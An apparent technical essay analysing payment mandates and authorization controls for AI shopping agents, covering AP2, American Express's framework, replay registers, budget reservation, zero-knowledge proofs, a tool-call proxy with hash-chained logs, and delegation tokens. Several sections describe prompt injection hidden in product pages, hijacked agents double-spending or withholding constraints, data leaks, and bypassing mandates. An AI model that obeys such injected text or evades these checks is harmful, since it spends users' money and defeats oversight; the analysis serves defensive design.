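These limits still permit some things the user may not want. AP2's sample has no constraint on the card, so the agent could try to charge a different one. The agent could also pay 199 dollars when a voucher on the shop's home page would have reduced the price to 150, or buy an item that can't be returned.

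The mandates also forbid some purchases the user would welcome. The cap applies to the whole payment, so the test rejects a 199-dollar pair with eight dollars of shipping, even if the user meant the cap to cover only the shoes. If the shop adds free shoelaces to the cart as a separate item, the quantities no longer match and the purchase fails. And the agent can't buy the same sneakers for 180 dollars from another shop.

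The ticket request comes from AP2, which uses it as an example of a purchase the agent can complete alone. The user wants two tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage, for no more than 1,000 dollars. The quantity and price are easy to express, but "close" is not. If the seller has published a seating plan with a code for each section, the model can list the sections it considers close:

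- two tickets, each for floor section A or floor section B
- from the official ticket seller
- at most 100000 cents
- valid until midnight on the day the sale opens

These limits permit seats in the last row of section A or behind a camera platform. They also permit one ticket in section A and one in section B, because the flow test accepts any mix, so the user and their companion could sit apart. They forbid a 990-dollar pair of tickets with a 20-dollar booking fee, as well as seats in the front row of section C, which may be closer to the stage than the back of section A. The limits also omit "as soon as they become available", so an agent that waited until the evening and bought the leftover seats would break no constraint.

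Someone could define a new constraint for the maximum distance from the stage, but ticket sellers would then have to support it and record the distance of every seat. Until then, a seller could ask the user to come back and confirm, but if the concert sells out in minutes, the user could lose the tickets during the delay.

The intent gap covers almost all of the third request, "buy my sister a really nice gift". The request names no product, shop or price, so the model has to supply all of them. It might choose three shops, a cap of 100 dollars and an expiry date a week away. AP2 doesn't require a line-items constraint, and if the model leaves it out, the agent can buy anything those shops sell for up to 100 dollars, even something unsuitable as a gift, such as drain unblocker. The mandates would also forbid a 110-dollar scarf that the sister would love and anything from a fourth shop.

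The model could narrow the mandate by first researching gifts and listing five. The user would then judge whether each one was nice, which no verifier can do. But then the user might as well pick one and approve the final purchase. Having the user approve the final purchase is probably the better design for requests that depend on taste, even though the user has to come back once.

### Intent Intelligence and the word "best"

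American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence on 13 October 2026, according to ABC Money. The company is both a card network and a card issuer, and the framework is meant to give the issuer the user's instructions before the agent buys anything. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes four stages:

1. The agent's side submits the user's instructions and constraints, such as the merchant and maximum budget. The user authenticates and approves them.
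2. The system creates an identifier for the approved intent and a token that represents its high-level constraints.
3. The token can be exchanged for a digital payment credential, which the agent uses in place of the real card number. The approved intent sets the scope of this credential.
4. The identifier and token help the firms involved check the purchase against the user's approval, and serve as evidence in disputes.

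The vocabulary is wider than AP2's in some respects. etailment's *American Express* (2026) reports that a user can authorise travel insurance on the condition that the agent has already booked the flights, which none of AP2's constraints can express. A user can also approve purchases from several merchants, such as shoes from one and socks from another. But the company confirmed that the framework had no live integrations, so nobody has shown how well these limits work in practice.

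It is also unclear how closely the system would check the goods. Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) gives an example from Hannah Bozian, a vice-president at American Express. A user asks for white Nike shoes in size 9, the agent mistakenly sends the order to Adidas, and the system blocks it. Checking the merchant's name alone would catch that mistake. To catch an order for black Nikes from the Nike shop, the system would need details of the cart. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists a separate service for sharing those details, but the service's specification was still under development in April 2026.

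American Express also plans to protect cardholders against agents' errors, but warns that claims may fail where the intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", giving "best" and "really nice" as examples. The company will need this kind of exclusion because it cannot check a purchase against a standard that exists only in the user's head, but such requests also give the agent the most freedom to choose badly.

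Agent providers could replace subjective words with measurable criteria. "The best headphones under 200 dollars" might become the headphones under 200 dollars with the highest customer rating in a named shop. An issuer could then check whether the agent had followed the instruction, but the new limit would be no closer to what the user wanted, because the user may care about comfort and sellers can buy false reviews.

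In a survey of 1,000 American adults by the payments company NMI, cited by etailment, 60 percent feared that an agent would spend more than they intended and 58 percent that it would buy the wrong item, size, colour or brand. A spending cap prevents overspending fairly well, but whether constraints can prevent a wrong purchase depends on how precisely the user can specify the item they want.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

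AP2 claims that even when prompt injection leads an agent to a bad choice, constraints keep the worst financial and logical consequences "strictly bounded".

The financial part of this claim is largely right, provided the payment firms enforce the cap. A hijacked agent with the user's card number could spend up to the card's limit at any shop that accepted it, whereas the sneaker mandates limit the loss to 200 dollars at one shop. The user knows this maximum before handing over the task. The cap works even if nobody detects the attack, because text on a web page cannot change the comparison between the price and the cap.

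The limit on goods is weaker because only the merchant runs the line-items test. A malicious merchant could hijack the agent with text on its product page, put a worthless item in the cart for 199 dollars and skip the test. The payment mandate would have the right payee and an amount under the cap, so the payment firms would approve it. The signed checkout could expose the fraud, but only after the purchase.

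An attack before approval is worse, because a hijacked agent can draft false limits that only the user's review can catch. Vague requests are more exposed to this attack because the agent has to read more pages, any of which may contain an injected instruction. An agent can draft the sneaker mandate from a product code on one page, but it has to read dozens of pages to list five nice gifts.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested prompt injection against an AP2 shopping system. They built four agents, one each for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider, all running on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. The user was present to approve each purchase. Every trial began with the same request for outdoor basketball shoes, and each condition had ten trials.

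In one attack, a merchant hid an instruction in a product description to make the agent rank that product first. The attack worked in all ten trials. In ten trials without it, no irrelevant product came first. In six of the attacked trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences, such as a preferred brand. In the other attack, a malicious user tried to persuade the agents to reveal another customer's data. The agents revealed it in two trials and partly attempted to in three more.

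These samples are small. By a standard calculation, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 percent, and two out of ten with a rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Debi and colleagues also measured rankings, not completed purchases, so a user who saw the wrong shoes ranked first could still have chosen others or rejected the cart.

They tested a system that used Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, an earlier design than the checkout and payment mandates of version 0.2. Their paper dates from January 2026, about three months before version 0.2 came out. The new version is not designed to prevent the manipulation, and it probably would not have changed the ranking result, because the agent ranks products before it asks anyone to sign or verify a mandate.

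If the user had already approved a mandate for one particular shoe, an honest merchant's line-items test would reject any other, even if the manipulated ranking favored it. But a request for "basketball shoes for outdoor use" contains no product code, so the agent would have to choose the products for the open mandate. The injected instruction could influence that choice, and the approved limits would then include the attacker's shoes.

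Mandates do little to prevent leaks of customer data, since an agent can reveal an address without buying anything. Version 0.2 requires a credential provider to verify mandates in deterministic code, but it lets a language model handle the provider's communication. One of the leaks happened because the system accepted a false identity that the attacker had typed. The remedy is ordinary access control, and Debi and colleagues recommend checks outside the model that compare each data request with the authenticated user's identity. AP2's constraint tests are checks of this kind for payments, but they do not cover every other use of the agent's access.

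### Bad choices without an attacker

An agent can also waste the user's money without anyone hijacking it. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. Customers wanted certain items and certain features, such as outdoor seating. The benefit of a purchase to a customer was:

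- utility = *V* × *F* − price

Here *V* is the dollar value of the customer's request, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the average price of a meal is 10 dollars, so *V* is 20, and a mandate permits any of three restaurants for up to 15 dollars. The first offers the right meal for 14 dollars, a benefit of 6. The second offers the same meal for 9 dollars, a benefit of 11. The third also charges 9 dollars but has no outdoor seating, so the customer loses 9. All three purchases pass the mandate's tests.

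The shopping agents often chose poorly when they had many options. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Anthropic's Sonnet-4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result suggests. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers better.

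The agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. A related test of list order used three identical businesses, and if the offers here were equally good, customers lost nothing by taking the first one. In a real market, though, this habit would reward sellers for answering quickly instead of offering better prices.

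In the same study, Bansal and colleagues had businesses add false awards, invented reviews or injected instructions to their descriptions. Sonnet-4.5 resisted nearly all of these, while GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the business that used injection. Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly resisted but was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest injections. The same model had failed in all ten of Debi and colleagues' ranking trials. The two studies used different tasks and attack wording, so an agent's resistance in one test is a poor guide to its resistance in another.

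The simulated customers did not use signed mandates, but a mandate would not have caught many of these mistakes. A price cap limits how much one bad choice costs but not how often the agent makes one, so an agent that regularly overpays by five dollars could pass every check for a year.

### When permitted purchases add up

Infobae reports that Bozian expects users to let agents restock household goods such as toilet paper without asking each time. Suppose a mandate permits one pack a week for a year, at up to 12 dollars a pack, but the household uses only one pack every two weeks. If the agent buys a pack every week, by the end of the year the household will have paid up to 624 dollars and have 26 packs it did not need. Every purchase would be within the limits, because the recurrence constraint restricts only the number of payments and no other constraint takes into account how many packs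 the household already has.

A budget constraint would limit the total for toilet paper, but AP2 evaluates each budget within a single open mandate. If a user has *k* active mandates, and *Bᵢ* is the most the agent can spend under mandate *i*, then:

- largest total loss = *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *Bₖ*

A user who approved the sneakers (200 dollars), the concert tickets (1,000), the gift (100) and a month of daily lunches (750) would have authorised up to 2,050 dollars. AP2 has no constraint that caps this total, and the user may never see the total because each approval screen shows the limits of one task.

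Purchases can also conflict for reasons unrelated to the total. An agent with separate mandates for a flight and a hotel might book a non-refundable room for Friday, then find that the only flight within its limits leaves on Saturday. Each purchase would be valid, but the user would have paid for a night they can't use. American Express's conditional purchases could prevent some of these conflicts by making the hotel booking depend on the flight, but the user or the model would still have to identify the condition in advance.

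Someone who can see all the user's payments could set an overall spending limit. Card issuers are well placed to do this, and American Express plans to let cardholders manage spending controls and active purchase intents in its app. A limit there could cap total spending across several agents, but only for purchases on its cards.

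## Checking the record when the agent acts

A spending cap protects the user only if somebody checks each payment against it. In the sneaker purchase, Demo Merchant and the payment firms are responsible for this check, and they have only the record and any notes they kept about earlier purchases.

### The merchant's checks

Demo Merchant receives the open checkout mandate, which contains the user's limits, and the closed one, which the agent signed for this cart. A full check has seven steps:

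1. Check the signature on the open mandate with the public key of an agent provider or credential issuer that the merchant trusts. This stops an agent from inventing its own limits.
2. Take the agent's public key from the open mandate and use it to check the signature on the closed one. This stops a thief who copied the open mandate but doesn't have the agent's private key.
3. Hash the open mandate and compare the result with `sd_hash` in the closed one. This stops an agent with several tasks from pairing the sneaker order with looser limits that the user approved for a camera.
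4. Check the intended recipient and the one-time number, or nonce. This stops someone who copied a closed mandate from presenting it to a different kind of verifier, or a second time.
5. Check the expiry times. This stops the agent from buying sneakers tomorrow under a mandate that lasted an hour.
6. Hash the latest checkout that the merchant signed and compare the result with `checkout_hash`. This stops an agent from approving one cart and completing another.
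7. Test the checkout against every constraint, and treat an unknown constraint as failed. This stops the agent from ordering a different shoe or two pairs in one cart.

AP2's lists of checks omit the recipient, nonce and expiry time, presumably because the underlying credential standards cover them. The recipient in its sample is just "merchant", which would be the same for every shop. Step 4 therefore can't distinguish Demo Merchant from a competitor, but step 6 can, because the competitor never signed that checkout.

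If a step fails, the merchant's receipt includes an error code. Two of AP2's four codes, `invalid_credential` and `invalid_mandate`, are final. After `unresolved_constraint`, the agent may bring the user back to approve the final purchase. The code `mandates_not_supported` means the merchant does not accept mandates for this action, and the agent may fall back to an ordinary checkout.

### The payment firms' checks

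The payment firms start before the merchant does, because the agent needs a payment token to complete the checkout:

1. The credential provider checks the signatures, the agent's key, the `sd_hash`, the recipient, the nonce and the expiry times, just as the merchant does, but on the payment mandates.
2. It tests the payment against the constraints. Here 19900 cents is below the cap of 20000, and Demo Merchant is on the list of payees. This stops overspending and payments to strangers.
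3. It releases a token that works only for this purchase, so a thief who steals the token can't spend it elsewhere.
4. The merchant passes the token to its payment processor, which compares `transaction_id` with the hash of the checkout. This stops anyone from using the sneaker payment for a television.
5. The processor also compares the hash of the open checkout mandate with the one in the open payment mandate. This stops an agent from combining one task's spending limit with another task's shopping list.

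AP2's rules conflict with this division of work. They require the credential provider to test every constraint before it releases the token, but it can't test the constraint behind the last comparison without the open checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant. A credential provider that followed the rules literally would have to return `unresolved_constraint` and refuse a legitimate purchase. The sample flow avoids the problem by leaving the comparison to the processor, though the rules don't explicitly allow the credential provider to skip it.

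### Withholding part of the record

The agent chooses which disclosures to send, so a hijacked agent might try to hide an inconvenient limit. Hiding is harmless if revealing more can only permit more. With *D* for the set of disclosures the agent reveals and *P*(*D*) for the purchases that then pass:

- if *D*₁ ⊆ *D*₂, then *P*(*D*₁) ⊆ *P*(*D*₂)

AP2's constraint types mostly meet this condition:

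| Constraint | What the agent can hide | Effect of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants, payees, payment instruments | entries in the list | fewer permitted choices |
| Line items | acceptable products | fewer matches between cart and list, so the test is harder to pass |
| Payment initiation providers, amount range, budget, recurrence, execution date, reference | no individual fields | none |

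An agent that withholds the whole open mandate gains nothing either, because it also withholds the only document that vouches for its key.

The danger is that an agent could hide an entire constraint. It can't do this in the sneaker sample, where one disclosure contains all the constraints. But AP2 also says that the agent shares "only constraints relevant to the closed Mandates" with the verifier, which suggests that some implementations may make each constraint a separate disclosure. A hijacked agent could then withhold the 200-dollar cap. The credential provider would see an unexplained digest in the list of constraints, but it couldn't tell whether this was a cap or one of the decoys that AP2 lets the trusted surface add. To be safe, verifiers should reject any open mandate with an undisclosed entry in that list, and AP2 should state this rule.

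### Two pairs for 398 dollars

A purchase can pass every check above and still be one purchase too many. Suppose a hijacked agent uses the sneaker mandates twice at the same moment:

1. It opens two checkouts at Demo Merchant, each for one pair at 199 dollars.
2. It signs a closed payment mandate for each, with a different nonce in each.
3. Two of the credential provider's servers receive the mandates. Each server finds that 199 is less than 200 and releases a token.
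4. The agent signs two closed checkout mandates, and the merchant finds one pair in each cart.
5. The user pays 398 dollars and receives two pairs.

All the signatures and hashes are correct, and the nonces don't help because both are new. The same thing can happen without an attacker if an agent's software gets no reply to its first order and tries again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to limit what agents can do, lists retries of operations with an unknown outcome among the problems that checking the initial request cannot solve.

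A signature check depends only on the document and the key, so it gives the same result every time and can't show whether the agent has already used the document. To detect a second purchase made with the same document, someone has to record the first, and every server that might receive the second has to check that same record.

AP2's rule against overlapping mandates, described earlier, applies only to the agent's side. After a successful purchase, the agent also narrows what it may still do under the open mandate, often to nothing. The payment firms may reject overlapping mandates or cancel tokens they have already issued, but they don't have to. AP2 therefore places the only firm obligation on the party it treats as a potential attacker. Deterministic code that controls use of the agent's key can meet that obligation, but the merchant and the payment firms can't tell whether that code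 exists.

The payment firms can't always take over the job, because they don't always see both purchases. If a mandate allows several shops and doesn't name a card, the possibilities are:

| The two purchases use | Who sees both, apart from the agent's side |
|---|---|
| one shop, one wallet | the shop and the credential provider |
| two shops, one wallet | the credential provider |
| one shop, two wallets | the shop |
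| two shops, two wallets | the card network, if both cards belong to the same one |

AP2 doesn't include merchants among the parties that may reject overlapping mandates, although in the third case the merchant may be the only outside party that could notice the overlap. A simple precaution is to name one card in the open mandate, so that all payments have to go through that card's network, which can count them.

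### A register of used mandates

Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay designed a shared register for AP2 (*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, 2026). Every request with a mandate has to pass through a gateway between the agent and the merchant or payment firm. The researchers are also concerned about theft from monitoring systems, since developers often log whole requests for debugging and anyone who can read those logs can copy a valid mandate.

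The gateway works in four steps:

1. It checks the signature.
2. It rejects the mandate if its timestamp is older than a fixed window, such as 60 seconds.
3. It computes a hash of the circumstances of the request and compares it with a hash in the signed mandate.
4. It tries to add the mandate's nonce to the register, and rejects the request if the nonce is already there.

The hash in the third step ties the mandate to its setting:

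- context hash = SHA-256(task, agent, merchant, scope)

In the fourth step, the gateway looks up the nonce and adds it to the register in a single indivisible operation, so if two copies of a mandate arrive together, only one can succeed. If these were separate operations, the gateway could look up the nonce for both copies before recording it for either, and accept both. The gateway must also check the context before it records the nonce. Otherwise, an attacker could use up a legitimate mandate by sending it to the wrong place.

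Lan and colleagues then switched the two new checks on and off in a simulation with three kinds of attack:

| Gateway | Same mandate, same setting | Same mandate, different setting | Redirected request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| With context hash | succeeds | blocked | blocked |
| With register of nonces | blocked | succeeds | succeeds |
| With both | blocked | blocked | blocked |

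The full gateway blocked every attack and rejected no honest request. These perfect scores follow almost directly from the design, since a gateway built to refuse repeated nonces will block attacks that reuse them. The results are useful because they show that neither check replaces the other. The baseline is weaker than the current protocol because the paper dates from February 2026, before AP2 version 0.2. A merchant that follows version 0.2 already compares each mandate with its latest checkout.

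The simulated cost was small. At 10,000 requests per second, checking one request took about 3.7 milliseconds:

- signature: 2.51 ms
- context hash: 0.20 ms
- register: 1.01 ms

The added checks took about 1.2 milliseconds. At the lowest load, the three averages were exactly 2.500, 0.200 and 1.000, which look more like values built into the simulation than measurements of a real system.

The memory figure needs correcting too. Lan and colleagues report a peak of about 12 megabytes and conclude that the register stops growing once the window is long enough. But each run lasted only 10 seconds, so the register never received more than 100,000 nonces, whatever the window. At the resulting 120 bytes per nonce, a full 60-second window would need about 72 megabytes and a 300-second window about 360. Either would still fit easily in memory.

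Another gap in the published procedure is that it rejects mandates that are too old but not those dated in the future. Suppose an agent's clock is five minutes fast. The gateway would delete the nonce after a minute but still accept the mandate as fresh for another five, so a thief who copied it from a log could use it about once a minute. Rejecting timestamps more than a few seconds ahead of the gateway's clock would prevent this.

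### What the register should record

The register of nonces stops a thief who copies a closed mandate, but not the hijacked agent in the sneaker example, which signs a new closed mandate with a new nonce for each pair. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway can't stop a manipulated agent from obtaining and using a valid mandate.

To catch the second pair, the register must keep an entry for the open mandate until that mandate expires. The entry's label should come from the signed content alone. If the label were `sd_hash`, which changes with the disclosures the agent sends, the register could record one open mandate as two. Hashing only the signed document avoids that problem, but if the hash includes the signature, the label can still change, because anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature (*r*, *s*) into another valid one, (*r*, *n* − *s*), without the private key.

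Retries cause another problem. If the merchant accepts the sneaker order but its reply gets lost, the agent may send the same closed mandate again. A gateway that returns "replay detected" has rejected only the copy, but the agent may think the purchase was rejected. AP2 lets the agent sign a new closed mandate after a rejection receipt, so the user would then get two pairs. The receipt wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it identifies the mandate by its hash, which is the same for both copies. The verifier should instead recognise the repeat and return the receipt from the first attempt.

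### Reserving money before spending it

A register that records only "used" or "unused" can't enforce a budget, because the user wants the agent to spend from it many times. Suppose a lunch budget has 30 dollars left and two orders of 25 dollars arrive together. Two servers each read a balance of 30 dollars before either updates it, so both approve and the agent spends 50 dollars. AP2 requires the verifier to add each approved amount to the running total, but it doesn't require the verifier to check the budget and update the total in one operation.

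*Provable Authority*, in which the company ChainIT describes its Authority Protocol, gives two requests that read the same balance as an example of how a limit can fail. Its remedy is to set money aside before anyone can spend it:

1. The system hashes the exact transaction, including the payer, payee, amount, fees and a nonce.
2. It reserves the amount against the budget in one indivisible operation.
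3. It issues a short-lived credential for that transaction and that reservation only.
4. The software that connects to the payment system uses up the credential as it commits the payment.

The reservation succeeds only if:

- money spent + money reserved + new amount ≤ budget

In the lunch example, the first order reserves 25 dollars. The second would put the total 20 dollars over budget, so the system refuses it before the agent has a way to pay. The agent's ordinary session credential lets it propose payments but not make them.

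Reserving part of a shared limit for each pending payment is the right approach, and hotels do something similar when they place a hold on a guest's card. Deciding when to release the reservation is difficult if the payment's outcome is unknown, because releasing it too early lets the agent overspend and waiting too long blocks legitimate purchases. ChainIT's paper describes the company's own product and includes an illustrative scenario but no section with test results.

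Some other designs depend on the same precaution without providing it. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents, which tracks an agent's history and budget to reject forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system makes admission decisions one at a time. A busy payment firm can meet that assumption only by putting all decisions about one budget in a single queue, or by reserving money as ChainIT proposes.

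### Proving that a limit holds without showing it

All of these checks require the verifier to read the limits. The credential provider, for example, sees the 200-dollar cap. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could avoid this. The agent would prove that the sneakers' 199-dollar price is within the cap, and the verifier would not learn whether the cap was 200 dollars or 2,000.

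Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose such a scheme and built a prototype. The agent sends four public values: its identifier, a hash of its plan, a nonce and a time. It keeps the plan and its authorization attributes private, along with a secret key *sk* and a random value *ρ*. The proof is meant to show that three conditions hold together:

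- Poseidon(*sk*, *ρ*) = identifier
- SHA-256(plan) = public hash of the plan
- Policy(attributes, plan) = 1

Poseidon is a hash function designed for these proofs, and the policy is a fixed test that returns 1 when the plan is allowed. The gateway then makes its decision:

- accept = proof is valid, and nonce is unused, and time is within the window

The proof doesn't remove the need for shared state, because a valid proof stays valid when someone sends it again. The proof must also cover the nonce. Otherwise an attacker could attach a new nonce to an old proof.

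On an ordinary desktop computer, over 20 runs, the prototype gave these averages:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the test | 531 arithmetic constraints |
| Preparing the private values | 62 ms |
| Making the proof | 352 ms |
| Checking the proof | 309 ms |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes |

The times include starting the software from the command line, so a service that stays running would probably be faster. A third of a second would hardly matter when buying one pair of sneakers, but it might matter for an agent that makes hundreds of small requests.

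Computing SHA-256 inside a proof of this type normally takes more than 20,000 constraints, and the prototype has only 531, so it probably computes the hash of the plan outside the proof. If so, nobody can reuse the proof with a different hash, but the proof doesn't show that the hashed plan is the one that passed the policy.

A larger problem is that none of the three conditions ties the private attributes to a person who granted them. If the cap is a private attribute, a hijacked agent can choose a cap of 5,000 dollars and produce a valid proof that its purchase is below it. The proof would need a fourth condition, that the user signed these attributes, which would make it larger and slower. Without that condition, the scheme can keep limits private but cannot replace a mandate.

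Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge several other limits. Nobody has independently audited the prototype, and it doesn't yet tie the proof to the circumstances of the request. Changing the policy means building a new test. The method also needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret values and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

They also stress that proving a request was allowed doesn't show that the agent carried out that request. A signed mandate doesn't show this either. In a purchase, the merchant can solve the problem by completing exactly the checkout whose hash it has just compared. But an agent could get permission to delete one file and then run its own command to delete another. Preventing that requires a control at the point where the deletion happens.

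### Acts that never reach a verifier

A mandate restrains an agent only if the agent has to present it. If the user has also saved a card number in the agent's browser, a hijacked agent can ignore the 200-dollar mandate and buy a 1,900-dollar television from a shop that doesn't support AP2, where nobody asks for a mandate.

The natural place to check a payment mandate is the credential provider, which releases the payment token only after verifying the mandate. This protects users only if the agent has no other way to pay, so it depends on their keeping card numbers and shop passwords away from the agent. Falling back to ordinary checkout is also safe only when a person has to complete it.

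Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the requirement that every protected operation pass a check. Zhou and Zhang explain that agents make this hard because one action can have effects in several tools and outside services, and permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a document but not to send it to anyone.

The systems in their survey put the check in different places. Progent checks the calls an agent makes to its tools, which is convenient, but a tool can do things that its call doesn't reveal. AgentBound restricts the program that runs the tool, and ceLLMate intercepts the browser's requests to websites. These lower-level checks cover more of the ways an agent can act, but they have to infer from a web request or file operation what the user would recognise as a purchase or a deletion. Another approach,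 illustrated by Zhou and Zhang's SUDP design, gives the password or key to a separate custodian, which checks the user's approval and carries out the matching operation itself. The agent therefore never holds anything it could use elsewhere.

### Mandato

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) applies signed mandates to any tool an agent can reach through the Model Context Protocol. The agent connects to a proxy, which checks each call and forwards the permitted ones to the tool server. The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy's cryptographic identity, so an agent cannot use them by contacting them directly. If an administrator leaves a server open to other connections, the mandate no longer limits what the agent does there.

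A Mandato mandate consists of grants. Each grant names a tool, sets conditions on the call, may add a quota, and states whether the call can go ahead automatically, needs a person's confirmation or is forbidden. A company might let a customer-service agent make refunds of up to 50 dollars automatically and up to 500 dollars with confirmation. The proxy would then decide as follows:

- 30-dollar refund: permit
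- 80-dollar refund: hold the call and ask a person
- 900-dollar refund: deny, because no grant covers it

The conditions can use only simple tests such as equality, lists and numeric ranges, and the decision does not involve a language model. A missing mandate, an invalid signature or an unknown tool also leads to a denial.

However, the published decision rule permits a call if any matching grant is automatic, even if another matching grant forbids it. Suppose the company adds a grant that forbids refunds to one suspicious customer. A 30-dollar refund to that customer still matches the automatic grant, so the rule permits it. This is a weakness because a "forbidden" grant has no more effect than no grant at all, while administrators would probably expect it to override the others.

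### What a chained log can show

Mandato's proxy also records every decision, including denials, in a hash-chained log like the one in Ganesan's design. With *rᵢ* for the content of entry *i* and *hᵢ* for its hash:

- *hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁, *rᵢ*)

If a log has 100 entries and someone alters or deletes entry 57, the later hashes no longer match. An auditor can find the break without trusting the company that runs the proxy, provided the auditor has a reliable copy of a later hash.

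That condition is important because computing the hashes requires no secret. An operator who deletes entry 57 can recompute everything after it and produce a log that looks intact. The operator can also cut off the last ten entries, and the remaining 90 will still form a valid chain. To prevent this, Mandato periodically sends a summary of recent entries to an outside timestamp service, after which the operator can't change the entries it covers. If the proxy does this every hour and an agent makes a disastrous refund at 2:10, the operator has 50 minutes to remove the entry before the 3:00 timestamp. Racioppi acknowledges this gap and suggests shorter intervals or a second party that also signs the log. Ganesan's authenticator comes close to the second remedy, since each service the agent contacts receives the latest hash.

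Timestamps can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If an agent reaches a tool by a route that avoids the proxy, the log will have no record of what the agent did there, even if every entry the proxy made is present and correctly timestamped. The log also shows what the proxy allowed and what the tool server reported, which may differ from what the server did.

Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi presents a test plan instead of results. The target for automatic decisions is to delay 95 percent of calls by no more than 5 percent of a tool's typical running time, which is 20 milliseconds for a tool that usually takes 400. The log should contain every call the tool servers receive, even when the tester restarts the proxy or shuts down its decision service. Racioppi also plans to measure how long people take to confirm a call and how often they abandon the request, because slow confirmation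 gives staff a reason to look for a way around the proxy.

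## Passing authority from one agent to another

A user asks a travel agent program to arrange a trip to Lisbon. The program passes the hotel booking to a second agent that specialises in hotels, and that agent uses a third to make the reservation. The hotel receives a booking from software the user has never heard of. The hotel needs evidence that a real person allowed the booking and that nobody along the way raised the spending limit.

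AP2 version 0.2 leaves delegation between agents out of scope. The user's open mandate names the travel agent's key, so a closed mandate signed by any other agent fails the check. The hotel-booking agent could search for rooms and let the travel agent sign for the chosen one, as long as the travel agent is still running. Otherwise, the user has to approve a new mandate for each additional agent, or the travel agent has to share its private key, which would let the other agents spend the whole trip's budget.

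A longer chain of signed permissions avoids this, because the hotel can trace the authority back to the first key. What the hotel then knows about the user depends on that key. A bank may have vouched for it, or it may belong to an agent provider that only claims to have asked the user.

### Narrowing the permissions at each hop

Attenuation means that each hop permits no more than the hop before it. With *Pᵢ* for the set of bookings that hop *i* permits:

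- *P*₃ ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁

The Lisbon trip might have these limits:

| Hop | From and to | May book | Dates of stay | Most it may spend | Permission expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user to travel agent | flights and hotels in Lisbon | 8–14 March | $1,500 | 1 February |
| 2 | travel agent to hotel-booking agent | hotels in Lisbon | 9–13 March | $600 | 20 January |
| 3 | hotel-booking agent to reservation agent | Hotel Tejo | 9–12 March | $480 | 15 January |

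On 14 January, the reservation agent can book three nights at $150 each, for a total of $450. It can't add a fourth night, because hop 3 ends the stay on 12 March. If it waits until 18 January, its permission will have expired, though the two agents above it could still book.

Suppose the hotel-booking agent dishonestly writes a limit of $900 into hop 3. A verifier can reject the whole chain because $900 exceeds the $600 in hop 2. Or it can test the booking against every hop, in which case the lowest limit applies:

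- highest permitted price = min(1,500, 600, 900) = 600

Attenuation checks compare each hop with the one above it, but not with other hops at the same level. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation between agents can branch and merge. If the travel agent hires three hotel-booking agents and gives each a limit of $600, each limit is below the user's $1,500, but together the three can spend $1,800. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total of spending for the whole trip.

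### Macaroons

Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014, tokens whose holders can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a hash that computes a short tag from a secret key and a message. Nobody can compute the tag without the key or recover the key from the tag.

With *k* for a secret that only the issuer has, the Lisbon chain looks like this:

- *t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier of the request)
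- *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, limits in hop 1)
- *t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, limits in hop 2)
- *t*₃ = HMAC(*t*₂, limits in hop 3)

Each tag is the key used to compute the next. The issuer computes *t*₀ and *t*₁ and gives the travel agent *t*₁ with the text of the limits. The travel agent adds its own limits, computes *t*₂, and passes on *t*₂ but not *t*₁. The reservation agent ends up with all three sets of limits but only the last tag. It could add a fourth restriction by using *t*₃ as a key. It would need *t*₂ to remove the $480 limit, and it can't recover *t*₂ from *t*₃.

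To check the macaroon, the issuer starts from *k*, recomputes every tag and compares the last one with the tag on the macaroon. The hotel can't do this without *k*. If it had *k*, it could create macaroons with any limits it liked, so Prakash (*AIP*, 2026) objects that every verifier is a potential forger. This problem matters little when one organisation both issues and checks the macaroons, but here the hotel would have to ask the issuer about each booking.

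*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons to delegate authority among agents on a single network. It compares them with OAuth Token Exchange, in which an agent gets a new, narrower token from a central server for each delegation. Macaroons made each delegation about 30 times faster and cut bandwidth to as little as a third. Agents in CAPMAS can delegate offline, but services still need the central server to check each macaroon.

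A macaroon also doesn't show who added a restriction, since any holder can add a line naming another agent. Veski and colleagues assume that agents run honest code even when their language models make mistakes. That may be reasonable inside one company, but the user in Lisbon relies on agents from companies they know nothing about.

### Signed chains

Biscuit tokens replace the shared secret with key pairs, so anyone with the first public key can check the chain. With *Lᵢ* for the limits in hop *i*:

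- *s*₁ = Sign(*sk*ᵣₒₒₜ, (*L*₁, *pk*₁))
- *s*₂ = Sign(*sk*₁, (*L*₂, *pk*₂))
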